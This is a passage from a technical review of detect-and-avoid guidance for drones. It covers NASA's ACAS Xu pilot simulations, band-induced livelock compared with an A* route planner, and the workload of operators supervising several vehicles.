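The June 2019 simulation included that noise, which an earlier NASA simulation had left out. The 16 participants were active-duty pilots of unmanned aircraft who had together flown them for more than 16,000 hours, mostly in combat. After about 90 minutes of training, each made four flights of about 45 minutes, two with each layout of the control station.

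Each flight contained six scripted intruders that would have hit the drone if the pilot had done nothing. Four first triggered a corrective alert. The other two triggered a resolution advisory immediately, because they suddenly climbed or descended towards the drone, or appeared late on its radar.

Monk, Keeler and colleagues, in *ACAS-Xu Run 5 Human-in-the-Loop Sim*, count 207 encounters with a resolution advisory. The script forced 127 of these. The other 80 began with a corrective alert and became urgent later, two thirds of them with intruders that only the radar could detect. The radar had a range of 6.7 nautical miles, and its corrective alerts lasted only about 15 seconds before the resolution advisory. In 37 of 65 such encounters, the pilot had not yet manoeuvred when the advisory came. The first turn command therefore interrupted many pilots while they were still deciding what to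 do or calling the controller.

The advisory was purely horizontal in 139 encounters, purely vertical in 14 and mixed in 54. Advisories averaged 4.5 heading updates each. A later briefing by the same team, *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020), gives four to five target headings per horizontal advisory, which would include the original one. NASA had already limited the station to one new heading every five seconds.

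Pilots sent the initial command after 2.89 seconds on average and met the five-second limit 97% of the time. Subsequent commands took 2.68 seconds on average, but pilots met the 2.5-second limit for these only 70% of the time. How often they complied depended heavily on the kind of command.

| Command | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Initial horizontal command | 88–98% |
| Later heading updates | 51% |
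| Vertical command alone | 85% |
| Vertical command issued together with a horizontal one | 95% |
| Vertical command added to a horizontal one | 96% |
| All vertical commands | 94% (64 of 68) |

The 51% comes from a strict measure of compliance. A pilot who kept turning right towards the earlier heading was counted as not complying with the new one, even though they were still following the general instruction to turn right.

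The timing makes this situation likely. The simulated drone turned at 3° per second. If the pilot sent the initial command after 2.89 seconds and the first update arrived at five seconds, the drone had turned only about 6° by then. Unless the original target was very close, the drone was still turning towards it, and a target further to the right would not have changed its movement for several seconds.

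In the debriefing, pilots described the heading updates as manageable but undesirable. They called the updates excessive and gave this as their main reason for not complying. Several updates could arrive before the aircraft reached its first target. Pilots also felt that the heading changes were larger than necessary. Advisories with five or more updates commonly took the aircraft 90° or more off course.

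### Did the updates destroy trust?

Katz and colleagues regard infrequent reversals as critical for keeping pilots' trust, and Sunberg and colleagues note that operators may be wary of optimised systems because they seem complex and unpredictable. The pilots in NASA's simulation did notice the instability of the advice. When Smith and colleagues asked them to rate the system's stability on a five-point scale, they gave corrective alerts 4.38 and the accompanying guidance 4.25, but resolution advisories only 3.81.

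Still, the drop was confined to heading updates. Compliance with initial turn commands stayed at or above 88%. ACAS Xu often added vertical commands as the fourth or fifth update in a series of headings, after the pilot had seen the advice change several times, but pilots still followed 96% of the added climbs and descents. These commands required a manoeuvre that the aircraft was not already making. Among vertical commands, compliance was lowest, at 85%, for those issued alone, and Monk and colleagues note that some of them called for a climb or descent already in progress.

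*ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results* (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier NASA test that allows a rough comparison with steadier advice. Five pilots of conventional aircraft received a series of prepared advisories. Some advisories gained a vertical or horizontal command after eight seconds, but none reversed or became stronger. Compliance was almost perfect, although the pilots had to enter each heading or climb rate themselves. They had no other tasks and no surrounding traffic, so the steadier advice cannot fully explain their compliance.

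Workload is a more plausible partial explanation. If updates came every five seconds and a pilot took 2.68 seconds to respond to each, they would occupy the pilot for more than half of the advisory, not counting time spent speaking to the controller. Ignoring some updates frees time for other work. But on average, pilots answered later commands slightly faster than the initial one. That average can include only the updates that pilots acted on, so it may not reflect the moments when they were busiest.

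Pilots may also have missed some of the updates. The station spoke the initial command, but NASA left out the spoken message for new headings because they came so often. In the FAA's forest-fire study, pilots took nearly twice as long to respond when the alert sound was off. NASA's pilots had just clicked on the screen that showed the new target, so they were better placed to see it, but neither briefing separates the updates that pilots saw and skipped from those they never noticed. The vertical commands, which pilots followed so reliably, came with a spoken message, so sound may explain some of the difference between 96% and 51%.

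The case for sound judgement depends on whether separation suffered, and the evidence is encouraging but indirect. Monk and colleagues measured the severity of each loss of DAA well clear as the percentage by which the intruder penetrated the protected volume. When the encounter began with a resolution advisory, the average was 1.10% for intruders that broadcast their position and 1.51% for those detected only by radar. The average was 7.53% in the earlier simulation with urgent warning alerts.

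These losses were low in severity, but pilots lost well clear in 39% of encounters in which a radar-only intruder immediately triggered a resolution advisory. In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Rorie and colleagues attribute the frequent losses with such intruders to the radar's limited range, and the low severity to the pilots' rapid responses.

Monk and colleagues also examined nine losses that began with a corrective alert about an intruder broadcasting its position. In six, the station wrongly showed that a climb or descent would be safe because it converted climb rates into altitudes without allowing for the drone's slow climb. In the other three, the pilot returned to course too soon, chose an ineffective manoeuvre or waited a long time for the controller on a busy frequency. They attributed none of the nine to an ignored heading update.

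However, the severity figures combine encounters in which pilots followed the updates with encounters in which they didn't. The average could be low because the initial turn produced most of the separation, or because low severity among pilots who followed every update offset higher severity among those who didn't. Comparing separation after followed and ignored updates would help, but could still mislead, since pilots may have skipped updates mainly in the easier encounters.

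The simulation also had no condition with fewer updates or with spoken ones. As a pilot saw more updates, more time had passed since the alert, the intruder was closer and the turn was further along, so the drop in compliance cannot be attributed to any one of these four factors. The briefings do not compare the pilots' first flights with their last, which would show whether compliance declined as they gained experience of the system. The results are strong evidence against a general collapse of trust within three hours of flying. They do not show whether pilots who worked with such a system for months would begin to doubt its initial commands as well.

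### Making the commands easier to follow

When the five pilots in the engineering analysis entered commands by hand, they needed 7.4 seconds for a horizontal command and 9.1 seconds for a combined one, both over the five-second limit. NASA therefore changed the control station to prefill commands before the main simulation began. The 2.89-second average suggests that this saved several seconds, although the two tests used different pilots and conditions. Pilots considered the feature necessary.

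Pilots who only have to click "Send" on a prefilled command may approve a target heading without examining it, a problem that response times do not show. Typing the heading would at least require them to read it. High compliance with the initial command is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if entering the command took effort. With automatic execution, the aircraft would manoeuvre without the pilot's prior approval.

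Limiting updates to one every five seconds directly reduced the number of changes, but it can delay a new heading by up to five seconds. In that time, two aircraft closing at 300 knots come about 2,500 ft nearer. A drone turning at 3° per second turns another 15°, and if the new command is a reversal, it needs five more seconds to undo that turn.

A gentler option is for the station to round headings to the nearest 5°, so that calculated values of 118°, 121° and 119° all appear as 120°. But rounding can enlarge a small fluctuation at a boundary. Values that alternate between 122° and 123°, for example, appear as 120° and 125°.

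Hysteresis avoids this by making the current heading harder to replace. Suppose a drone is flying east (090°) and receives a command to turn right to 120°. For four seconds, sensor noise makes the calculated heading wander. From the fifth second, the intruder is turning and the drone needs to make a larger turn. The table compares three remedies, with a margin of 10° for hysteresis.

| Time | Calculated heading | Rounded to 5° | One update every 5 s | Changed only if 10° or more away |
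|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120° | 120° | 120° | 120° |
| 1 s | 123° | 125° | 120° | 120° |
| 2 s | 119° | 120° | 120° | 120° |
| 3 s | 122° | 120° | 120° | 120° |
| 4 s | 120° | 120° | 120° | 120° |
| 5 s | 125° | 125° | 125° | 120° |
| 6 s | 129° | 130° | 125° | 120° |
| 7 s | 133° | 135° | 125° | 133° |
| 8 s | 134° | 135° | 125° | 133° |
| Changes | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With hysteresis, the pilot receives one change instead of eight, but it comes two seconds after the calculated heading began a justified change. The five-second limit also produces one change here, and it arrives sooner, but at eight seconds the pilot's target is 9° out of date.

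In this example the two-second delay makes no difference. If the pilot sent the initial command after three seconds, the drone is passing 102° when the new target appears, and it has to keep turning right for either heading. The same delay would matter if the drone had already reached 120° and stopped turning. A good rule should therefore depend on where the aircraft is in its turn and whether the new advice increases or reduces the avoidance manoeuvre.

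### What later versions changed

The next version of the software, Run 5.1, took account of both. According to Monk and colleagues, it issued a new target heading only if the drone had come within 23° of the current one. It also applied a five-second limit, but only to updates that weakened the advisory, so a command to turn further could still come sooner.

In late 2019, NASA tried the new version in 12 encounters, with a researcher at the controls instead of a pilot. There were between three and four headings per advisory, down from between four and five. The first update came after about 11.7 seconds, up from five. The 23° rule would produce roughly this delay for a 50° turn, because a drone that starts turning after three seconds at 3° per second comes within 23° of its target after 12 seconds. Later updates, however, came every four to five seconds, much as before.

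The first update usually enlarged the turn, and the second reduced it. Monk and colleagues suggest that a larger initial turn could make some updates unnecessary. This might suit pilots who dislike repeated commands, but the same pilots had complained that the turns were already too large. If the initial estimate of the danger is too high, a larger turn takes the drone further off course than necessary.

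Announcing the heading updates also remained a problem. NASA had kept them silent, but the FAA made clear that a real system would have to speak them. Pilots did not want a spoken message for every new heading, and an announcement every five seconds would compete with the radio just when the pilot has to tell the controller about the turn. Spoken updates would be more tolerable if they came less often.

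In March 2020, RTCA, the American organisation that publishes the technical standards for this equipment, agreed to form a small group under a NASA researcher to draft display and sound requirements for horizontal advisories (RTCA, 2020). In June, RTCA chose several topics from the comments on the draft standard for focused discussion, including the rate of horizontal updates. By September the developers had cut heading updates by 50%. They claimed the change had "no safety trade-off" because the logic still guided the aircraft to a safe direction, according to the minutes of that month's meeting (RTCA, 2020). RTCA published the standard, DO-386, in late 2020 (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous*).

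The minutes do not give the number of headings that remained. If the developers started from Run 5.1, which had two or three updates after the initial command, halving the updates would leave one or two. The advice would then be much closer to the single steady turn that many pilots in the 2019 simulation had flown anyway.

The safety simulations presented at the September meeting used modelled pilots, who responded to an initial advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three. Sensor noise still caused problems in a few encounters. In one, the tracker followed a turning intruder poorly, and the drone turned right and moved closer to it. A pilot who ignored a late correction in such an encounter might hold the drone on the wrong course. In most of the 2019 encounters, ignoring late corrections seems to have done little harm. With fewer updates, each one is more likely to matter,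 and pilots used to treating them as redundant would have to relearn when to respond.

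## Guidance that turns an aircraft back and forth

The turn commands in NASA's simulation at least gave pilots a heading to fly, but the remain-well-clear bands that appear before these commands leave the pilot to choose a heading and decide when to return to the route. In computer simulations, a pilot who follows this guidance exactly can zigzag for minutes without getting past the other aircraft.

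### How a band recedes and returns

ACAS Xu divides the headings around the drone's current track into 13 bands, each 15° wide, reaching 97.5° to either side. The display shows the bands to avoid as a yellow arc on the edge of a compass. The software derives the bands from the same cost tables as the turn commands and updates them every second. It uses the positions and speeds of both aircraft but not their planned routes, and at this stage it does not coordinate with the other aircraft's system.

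Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, simulated a pilot who follows the bands by a simple rule. If the drone is flying 090° and the bands cover 075° to 120°, the pilot turns left to 075°, the nearest edge. When the bands no longer cover the way back, the pilot returns towards the original course. This produces a cycle:

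1. The bands cover the current course, and the pilot turns away from the intruder.
2. On the new heading the danger is less immediate, so the bands recede.
3. The pilot turns back towards the original course.
4. The aircraft converge again, and the bands return.

In one encounter, two drones fly at 120 knots on courses 90° apart. The intruder comes from the right and holds its course because it has the right of way. The other drone first turns left about 100 seconds before the two would collide. Within one 35-second period, it then turns away from the intruder three times and back twice. It finally passes in front of the intruder at a distance of 1.9 km, without losing DAA well clear. The drone maintains adequate separation but has poor manoeuvre stability.

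### Why a 45-degree encounter can end in livelock

When the courses are only 45° apart, the same rule may never get the drone past the intruder. Suppose the intruder is flying north (000°) and the drone north-east (045°), both at 120 knots, 100 seconds before a collision. They are about 15,500 ft apart, with the intruder on the drone's right. The table compares the drone pilot's options, ignoring the time the turn takes.

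| Drone's heading | Speed relative to the intruder | Closest distance | Time to cross the intruder's track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 045° (no turn) | 92 knots | 0 ft | 100 s |
| 015° (30° left) | 31 knots | about 4,000 ft, passing in front | 273 s |
| 000° (45° left) | 0 knots | about 15,500 ft | never |
| 075° (30° right) | 146 knots | about 4,000 ft, passing behind | 73 s |

Either 30° turn gives a miss distance just above the limit for DAA well clear. The right turn takes the drone behind the intruder in 73 seconds. The left turn takes about four and a half minutes, because the aircraft are then flying in nearly the same direction. A 45° left turn makes their courses parallel, so the drone never crosses the intruder's path.

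The simulated pilot turns left because that edge is nearer, but does not hold the new heading. If the pilot flies 015° for 30 seconds and returns to 045°, the aircraft will still pass within about 410 ft of each other. They will do so 90 seconds after the return, rather than the 70 seconds that would have remained without the detour, so the turn delays the conflict by 20 seconds and hardly reduces it. ACAS Xu's bands will not follow these figures exactly, but the delay helps explain why the original course can briefly seem acceptable again.

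In the simulated 45° encounter, the drone turns left and right several times until it is flying roughly parallel to the intruder. Its destination is on the other side of the intruder's track, and the bands are still active when the run ends. This is a livelock, a computer science term for processes that keep changing state without finishing their tasks. The 90° encounter ends better because a left turn slows the drone's progress less. Turning 30° left reduces its speed across the intruder's track from 120 knots to 104, compared with 85 knots to 31 in the 45° encounter.

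Small changes can alter the result. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, found a livelock at 45° when both drones flew at the same speed and the manoeuvring drone responded after 12 seconds. A faster drone passed in front of the intruder, but only after flying 10.6 km further than planned. In a run with sensor errors and a variable delay, the drone turned right and passed behind the intruder. This added only 3.3 km to its flight, but the drone lost DAA well clear. When both pilots followed their bands, the two drones forced each other away from their destinations.

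### Response delay and sensor noise

Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, simulated a wider range of encounters, building on their earlier *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (2023). They created 72 encounters by varying the crossing angle (four values), the speed of one aircraft (two values) and the combination of climb, descent and level flight (nine combinations). In each, two drones with ACAS Xu would collide if neither manoeuvred. They ran every encounter once without sensor errors and ten times with them, and repeated this for 15 combinations of what the pilots followed and how fast they responded.

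In one example of the oscillation, the drones' courses were 45° apart and one drone was climbing while the other descended. Both pilots followed the horizontal and vertical bands. When the delay was mostly 14.5 seconds, including 10 for a call to the controller, each set of bands changed every six to seven seconds. The drones swerved and changed height several times before getting past each other, and flew a combined 5.1 km of extra horizontal distance. Without the call, the delay was mostly 4.5 seconds and the bands changed about every four seconds. The drones were still in livelock when the simulation stopped, five minutes after the original collision time, and had flown an extra 16.3 km.

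Across both sets of bands, each pilot would have seen about 17 changes a minute with the long delay and 31 with the short one. Not every change calls for a manoeuvre, but a pilot has to look at the display to find out. The drones did not lose DAA well clear in either run.

The faster response probably made the oscillation worse because a delay keeps the aircraft on one course for longer, much as hysteresis does. A pilot who takes 14.5 seconds to respond is still moving away from the intruder after the bands have receded, so a larger gap opens before the turn back. A pilot who responds in 4.5 seconds turns back before the gap has grown much, and the bands soon return. But in Stroeve's 90° encounter, cutting the delay from 12 seconds to 1 second made the swings shallower and reduced the extra distance from 5.1 km to 3.7 km.

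Adding sensor errors to the 45° encounter with the short delay ended the livelock in seven of ten runs; in the other three, it lasted until the end of the run. Without errors, both drones respond in much the same way in each cycle, and neither gets ahead. An error that makes one drone's band appear slightly early or late can break this pattern and let them pass.

The results cover separation in all 72 encounters. "Long-lasting" means a drone was still receiving guidance or advisories more than two minutes after the original collision time.

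| What the pilots followed | Usual delay | Lost well clear, no sensor errors | Lost well clear, with errors | Long-lasting, no errors | Long-lasting, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical bands | 4.5 s | 2.8% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 6.5% |
| Horizontal and vertical bands | 14.5 s | 9.7% | 4.2% | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| Vertical bands only | 4.5 s | 12.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Vertical bands only | 14.5 s | 23.6% | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
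| Horizontal bands only | 4.5 s | 16.7% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Horizontal bands only | 14.5 s | 27.8% | 21.4% | 8.3% | 12.7% |

Over the whole set of encounters, slow responses made lost separation more common, although they helped the drones pass each other in the illustrated encounter. Without sensor errors, every long-delay setting in the table had at least one near mid-air collision, in which the drones came within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. None occurred when pilots also followed the later resolution advisories. Faster responses increased the share of long-lasting encounters only when the sensors were perfect. With realistic errors, the faster pilots did at least as well on both measures.

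A pilot who finds the moving bands tiresome would also gain little by ignoring them and waiting for a resolution advisory. Simulated pilots who waited lost well clear in 69% to 89% of runs with sensor errors, depending on whether they manoeuvred vertically, horizontally or both.

These pilots never considered right-of-way rules or took instructions from a controller, and either might have stopped the two drones from manoeuvring against each other. Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, note that livelock did not occur in NASA's simulation with human pilots. But one pilot in that simulation did lose separation by returning to course too soon, the step that restarts the cycle.

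### Planning a route around the conflict

Stroeve and Kroon propose a system that gives the pilot a complete route. It uses intent, meaning the routes that the aircraft plan to fly, and A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network of points. The system works in five steps:

1. The aircraft share their estimated positions and speeds. The software looks 180 seconds ahead and adds up a risk cost that depends on how close they will come. If the total reaches a threshold, there is a conflict.
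2. The aircraft share their planned routes, and one of them, or a station on the ground, plans for all.
3. The planner starts with the aircraft that should give way. It divides that aircraft's future path into steps of ten seconds, and at each step the aircraft can fly straight on or turn 20° left or right.
4. A* finds the cheapest path to the destination. Each step costs one unit, plus any risk cost.
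5. The planner does the same for the next aircraft while keeping the other routes fixed, and repeats the process until the routes hardly change.

The risk cost at each point is

risk cost = 3 × e^(−*D*²/2)

where *D* is the predicted distance between the aircraft divided by the uncertainty of the prediction in that direction. The cost is 3 when the predicted positions coincide, 0.41 when *D* is 2 and 0.03 when *D* is 3. A detour of two steps is therefore worth taking if it removes more than two units of risk.

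Three choices every ten seconds give more than 387 million possible paths in three minutes. A* avoids examining most of them by scoring each partial path and extending the one with the lowest score first. The score adds the steps taken and the risk collected so far to the fewest steps that could remain. In an invented example, a path straight ahead has taken 10 steps, has collected 9 units of risk and has at least 20 steps to go, so its score is 39. A path that bends behind the intruder has taken 10 steps, has collected 1 unit of risk and has at least 21 steps to go. Its score is 32, so the search extends it first. The estimate of the remaining steps is the straight-line distance, which is never too high, so the search cannot discard the complete path with the lowest score by mistake.

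The software then keeps the same route unless it detects a new conflict or an aircraft strays too far from its planned position or heading. The pilot therefore has one plan to assess, which includes the way back to the destination.

### The simulated comparison with ACAS Xu

Stroeve and Kroon compared the two systems in eight encounters at a constant height, with four crossing angles and two speeds for one of the drones. One or both drones had the system, depending on the scenario. The figures below come from 8,000 runs per system with random sensor errors, random response delays or both.

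| Result | ACAS Xu bands | A* route |
|---|---|---|
| Lost DAA well clear | 24.65% | 0% |
| Near mid-air collision | 0.15% | 0% |
| Mean closest horizontal distance | 2.1 km | 2.1 km |
| Mean extra distance, both drones together | 8.5 km | 0.95 km |

The average separation was the same, but the A* system achieved it more consistently and with about a ninth of the extra distance. Sensor errors had reduced lost separation in the 2024 encounters, but here they increased it for ACAS Xu. When both drones had ACAS Xu and responded after four seconds, they never lost well clear in runs without sensor errors but lost it in 14.75% of runs with errors. Noise is not a remedy for livelock, because it may break up a livelock in one encounter and cause a bad turn in the next.

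The 24.65% figure comes from a small set of encounters in which every pair of drones was on an exact collision course and could manoeuvre only by turning. According to the 2024 paper, the developers of ACAS Xu found losses in about 10% of a much larger set of encounters.

The two systems also worked from different information. The A* system used positions that the aircraft shared instantly over a perfect link. ACAS Xu used these too, but it also measured the intruder's range and bearing itself, with typical bearing errors of 12°. Part of the A* system's robustness may therefore come from cleaner data.

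The A* system also started earlier, about 190 seconds before the original collision time, compared with about 100 for ACAS Xu. In the 45° encounter described above, a pilot who turns at 190 seconds needs to turn only about 16° to miss the intruder by 4,000 ft. At 100 seconds the turn is 30°, and at 60 seconds it is 51°. The A* system also sent one drone behind the other, whereas ACAS Xu typically turned it away. An early turn behind the intruder would have prevented much of the oscillation, whichever software proposed it.

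### What nine remote pilots thought

Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues then showed both kinds of guidance to nine professional remote pilots, who had 30 to 2,000 hours of drone experience. Each pilot watched eight videos in an online session of 70 to 90 minutes. The videos covered the 90° and 45° encounters with each system, once with north at the top of the display and once with the drone's track at the top. After each video, the pilots rated how much they agreed with the turns. Scores run from 0% (strongly disagree) to 100% (strongly agree).

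| Result | ACAS Xu bands | A* route |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean agreement with the turns in any clip | 42% | 75% |
| Comments that the pilot would manoeuvre differently | 43 | 20 |
| Comments that the drone turned left and right too much | 13 | 0 |
| Comments that it was unsafe, stuck or making no progress | 6 | 0 |
| Correct choice of a diagram of both tracks | 78% | 81% |
| Pilots who preferred the system | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

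The ninth pilot had no preference and said it would depend on the operation. The 13 comments on oscillation may come from a few pilots who repeated the complaint after several clips. Still, agreement with the ACAS Xu turns was lowest in the later clips, where the drone went back and forth. Some pilots strongly disagreed with the turns, while others found them acceptable and did not mind that the drone ended up flying parallel to the intruder.

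The pilots mostly understood how each system arrived at its guidance, but they often could not see how following the bands would get the drone safely past the intruder. Several also found the frequent updates busy and distracting. An operator who cannot see how the advice will resolve the encounter may distrust it.

The pilots rated the A* system as more competent, more trustworthy and less risky. The difference in competence was very large. The differences in trust and perceived risk were statistically significant, but Stroeve and colleagues calculate that nine participants were too few to measure effects of that size reliably. The order of the videos also affected the risk ratings. The four pilots who saw the route guidance first rated the bands as riskier than the other five did, presumably because they could compare them with something better.

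The experiment favoured the route guidance in other ways. The pilots watched a scripted pilot instead of flying, so they could not show how they would have used the bands themselves. The scripted pilot responded within one second, always turned to the nearest edge and returned to course whenever possible. Many of those who disagreed wanted to turn right early and pass behind the intruder. ACAS Xu allows this, since a pilot may turn through the bands to their far edge. They were therefore partly criticising the script, and a pilot who departed from it by making this turn early enough would be exercising sound judgement.

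The script was also known to cause oscillation in both encounters. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that ACAS Xu may do better at wider angles or with larger differences in speed, where the pilots' preference might be weaker. They were also testing a system that two of them had designed, although they did not tell the participants where either system came from.

### Steadier advice or a better plan?

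The pilots' preference does not show which feature of the route guidance they valued. Unlike the bands display, the route display had the drone's planned route, the intruder's route, a green block for the advised heading and a line for the expected distance between the aircraft. Monk and Roberts report in *Maintain and Regain Well Clear* that earlier simulations had found benefits from displays with predictive information, so the additional lines could have raised the ratings even if the advice had been no steadier. The lines also had a drawback, as pilots commented six times that it was hard to maintain a mental picture with the route display, against once for the bands.

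Steadiness alone would not solve the 45° encounter. A drone that turns parallel to the intruder and stays there makes no reversals, but it never reaches its destination. The flight would score excellently on a count of reversals, and only the extra distance would reveal the problem. A rule that kept the bands from changing so often could therefore make the display steadier without getting the drone past the intruder.

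The guidance also has to account for where the drone is going. Wang, Wu and Monk (2021), in *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning*, point out that most manoeuvre guidance does not directly consider how the aircraft will regain its route. Doing so requires only the drone's own flight plan, which its operator already has. *Route-Recapturing State-Based Horizontal Maneuver Strategy for Automated Detect-and-Avoid*, a NASA report, sets out a method that selects a single turn and takes into account what returning to the planned path would require. The method needs the intruder's position and speed but not its intentions.

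Knowing the intruder's intentions probably added little in Stroeve and Kroon's two-aircraft encounters, because the intruder planned to fly straight at constant speed, as a simple forecast from its position and speed would predict. Most of the benefit must then have come from the earlier start, the turn behind the intruder, the drone's own destination and the commitment to one plan. Shared intentions should matter more when the intruder is about to turn, or when several aircraft have to avoid one another. In a simulated encounter between three drones, two did not reach their destinations with ACAS Xu, while all three reached them with the A* system. A further 400 three-aircraft runs of the A* system, with random errors and delays, produced no loss of well clear.

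Other work also suggests that intent helps in denser traffic. In *iFly in BlueSky*, a simulation study from Delft University of Technology, a method that used intent had far fewer conflicts and losses of separation than MVP, which did not use intent. However, when aircraft did lose separation, they came closer together than under MVP. A shared plan also depends on everyone keeping to it. *Safer drone operations in increasingly congested airspace*, from NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre that developed the A* system, warns that a pilot who ignores the advised route may make the conflict worse. Skipping a redundant heading update from ACAS Xu is less risky than leaving a route that another aircraft is relying on.

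An experiment could separate these effects by letting pilots fly the same encounters with four displays: the present bands, the bands with both planned routes drawn in, a steady route calculated without the intruder's intentions, and the full A* route. All four would need to start at the same time, or an earlier warning could explain the difference. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could serve as a fifth condition. The system uses intent with model predictive control, which normally recalculates its plan at every step. If pilots accepted its advice as readily as a fixed route, knowing the destination would seem to matter more than keeping the advice unchanged.

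## How often one operator of several vehicles can be prompted

How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on how often the vehicles produce advisories and how long each response takes. A pilot with one aircraft can watch a moving band until it settles, but an operator with six may still be dealing with the second aircraft when an advisory arrives from the fifth.

### When advisories start to queue

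Suppose an operator supervises six vehicles. Each sends four advisories an hour, and the operator needs 90 seconds to read, decide and answer each one. That makes 24 advisories and 2,160 seconds of work in an hour of 3,600 seconds, a utilisation of 60%. The general formula is

utilisation = (vehicles × advisories per vehicle per hour × seconds per response) ÷ 3,600

If each vehicle sends eight advisories an hour instead of four, answering them all takes 4,320 seconds, or 120% of the hour. The operator can answer at most 40 of the 48 advisories that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by eight an hour. A new advisory waits about 12 minutes for an answer after one hour and about 24 minutes after two.

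Queues form well before 100%, because advisories do not arrive at even intervals. At 60% utilisation, an advisory that arrives at a random moment has a 60% chance of finding the operator busy. Let *u* be the utilisation, *s* the response time and *w* the average wait. The new advisory may have to wait for the current response to end. The operator is busy for a share *u* of the time, and on average half of that response remains, so this adds *u* × *s* ÷ 2. It must also wait for the advisories already in the queue. Their average number is the arrival rate times *w*, and each takes *s* seconds, which adds *u* × *w*. Putting the two parts together and solving for *w* gives

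*w* = (*u* × *s*) ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

As *u* approaches 1, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula to the six vehicles. In the last column, the average response time is still 90 seconds, but response times vary, with many short ones and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). The average wait then doubles, because one long response delays every prompt queued behind it.

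| Advisories per vehicle per hour | Utilisation | Average wait if every response takes 90 s | Average wait if responses vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 19 s | 39 s |
| 4 | 60% | 68 s | 2 min 15 s |
| 5 | 75% | 2 min 15 s | 4 min 30 s |
| 6 | 90% | 6 min 45 s | 13 min 30 s |
| 8 | 120% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Going from four advisories per vehicle to six adds half as much work again, but it makes the average wait six times as long.

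These figures assume that advisories arrive independently, and that the operator answers them in order, never drops one and has no other work. They are also long-run averages, which a short busy spell may not reach. In real operations, a thunderstorm can trigger advisories from all six vehicles at once, which lengthens the queue. An operator who sees a queue may hurry, which shortens it but may lead to worse decisions. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a fuller model, in which software agents and vehicles also count as servers, the queueing term for whatever does the work.

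In such a queue, the operator cannot handle detect-and-avoid alerts in order of arrival, because a corrective alert gives at most 55 seconds' notice and the average wait at 60% utilisation is 68 seconds. If the operator finishes the current response and then handles the alert before anything else in the queue, the average wait falls to 27 seconds, about half the time available. If the operator drops the current task at once, there is no wait, but the operator must later work out where the interrupted task stood.

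### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied less urgent prompts to approve a new schedule from an automated planner. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes the simulator. One person supervises a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search for hidden targets, follow them and destroy hostile ones. The planner assigns tasks to the vehicles, while the operator identifies targets, marks areas to search, answers chat messages and approves every weapon launch.

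When the planner finds a schedule that it scores higher than the current one, a button turns green and a sound plays. The operator can open a screen that compares the two schedules, then accept, reject or modify the new one. If the operator does nothing, the vehicles continue with the last approved plan. A late answer therefore reduces efficiency, which is less serious than the loss of an aircraft that may follow a late response to a resolution advisory.

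Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested prompts at intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. The planner could produce schedules within seconds, but the simulator held them until the interval ended. Operators could also ask for a new schedule at any time. Rapid replanning raised their workload and led to poorer performance by the whole system.

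In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report that about 35% of participants found the planner frustrating and at least a third ignored the prompts' preset intervals. Participants who worked with the prompts performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them.

When NASA's pilots skipped a heading update in ACAS Xu, they saved themselves work by holding a turn they had already begun. The MIT participants who ignored prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative added to their work, and Cummings and colleagues found that this also kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

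Because these participants chose their own strategy, the comparison does not prove that they would have done better by following the prompts. Those who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft, and people with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner. Skill or attitude may explain part of the difference. Still, when an operator rejects the planner's timing and then replans more often, distrust seems a better explanation than overload.

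Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, reports operator utilisation in a demanding version of the task with prompts at fixed intervals. With prompts every 30 seconds, operators on average spent almost the entire mission above 70% utilisation, while with prompts every 45 seconds they exceeded 70% only briefly at the start. The extra work did not significantly improve performance.

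Tasks other than scheduling, such as chat and target identification, already took up about 45% of the operators' time, which is why a 15-second difference mattered. If each prompt takes eight seconds to handle, prompts every 30 seconds add 27 percentage points and bring utilisation to 72%. Prompts every 45 seconds bring it to 63%, and prompts every 120 seconds to 52%. An interval that suits an operator with little else to do may therefore be too short for an operator who is busy with chat.

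Clare also built a computer model of how overload develops. When the simulated operator notices that the mission is going badly, they intervene more often. Above 70% utilisation, each intervention becomes less valuable, so performance worsens and the operator intervenes even more. In one run, this cycle began at about 80%. Clare built the decline above 70% into the model, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement of human limits. It is consistent with the queueing formula, in which the average wait is slightly longer than the time a response takes at 70% utilisation and twice that time at 80%.

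### Letting operators set the interval

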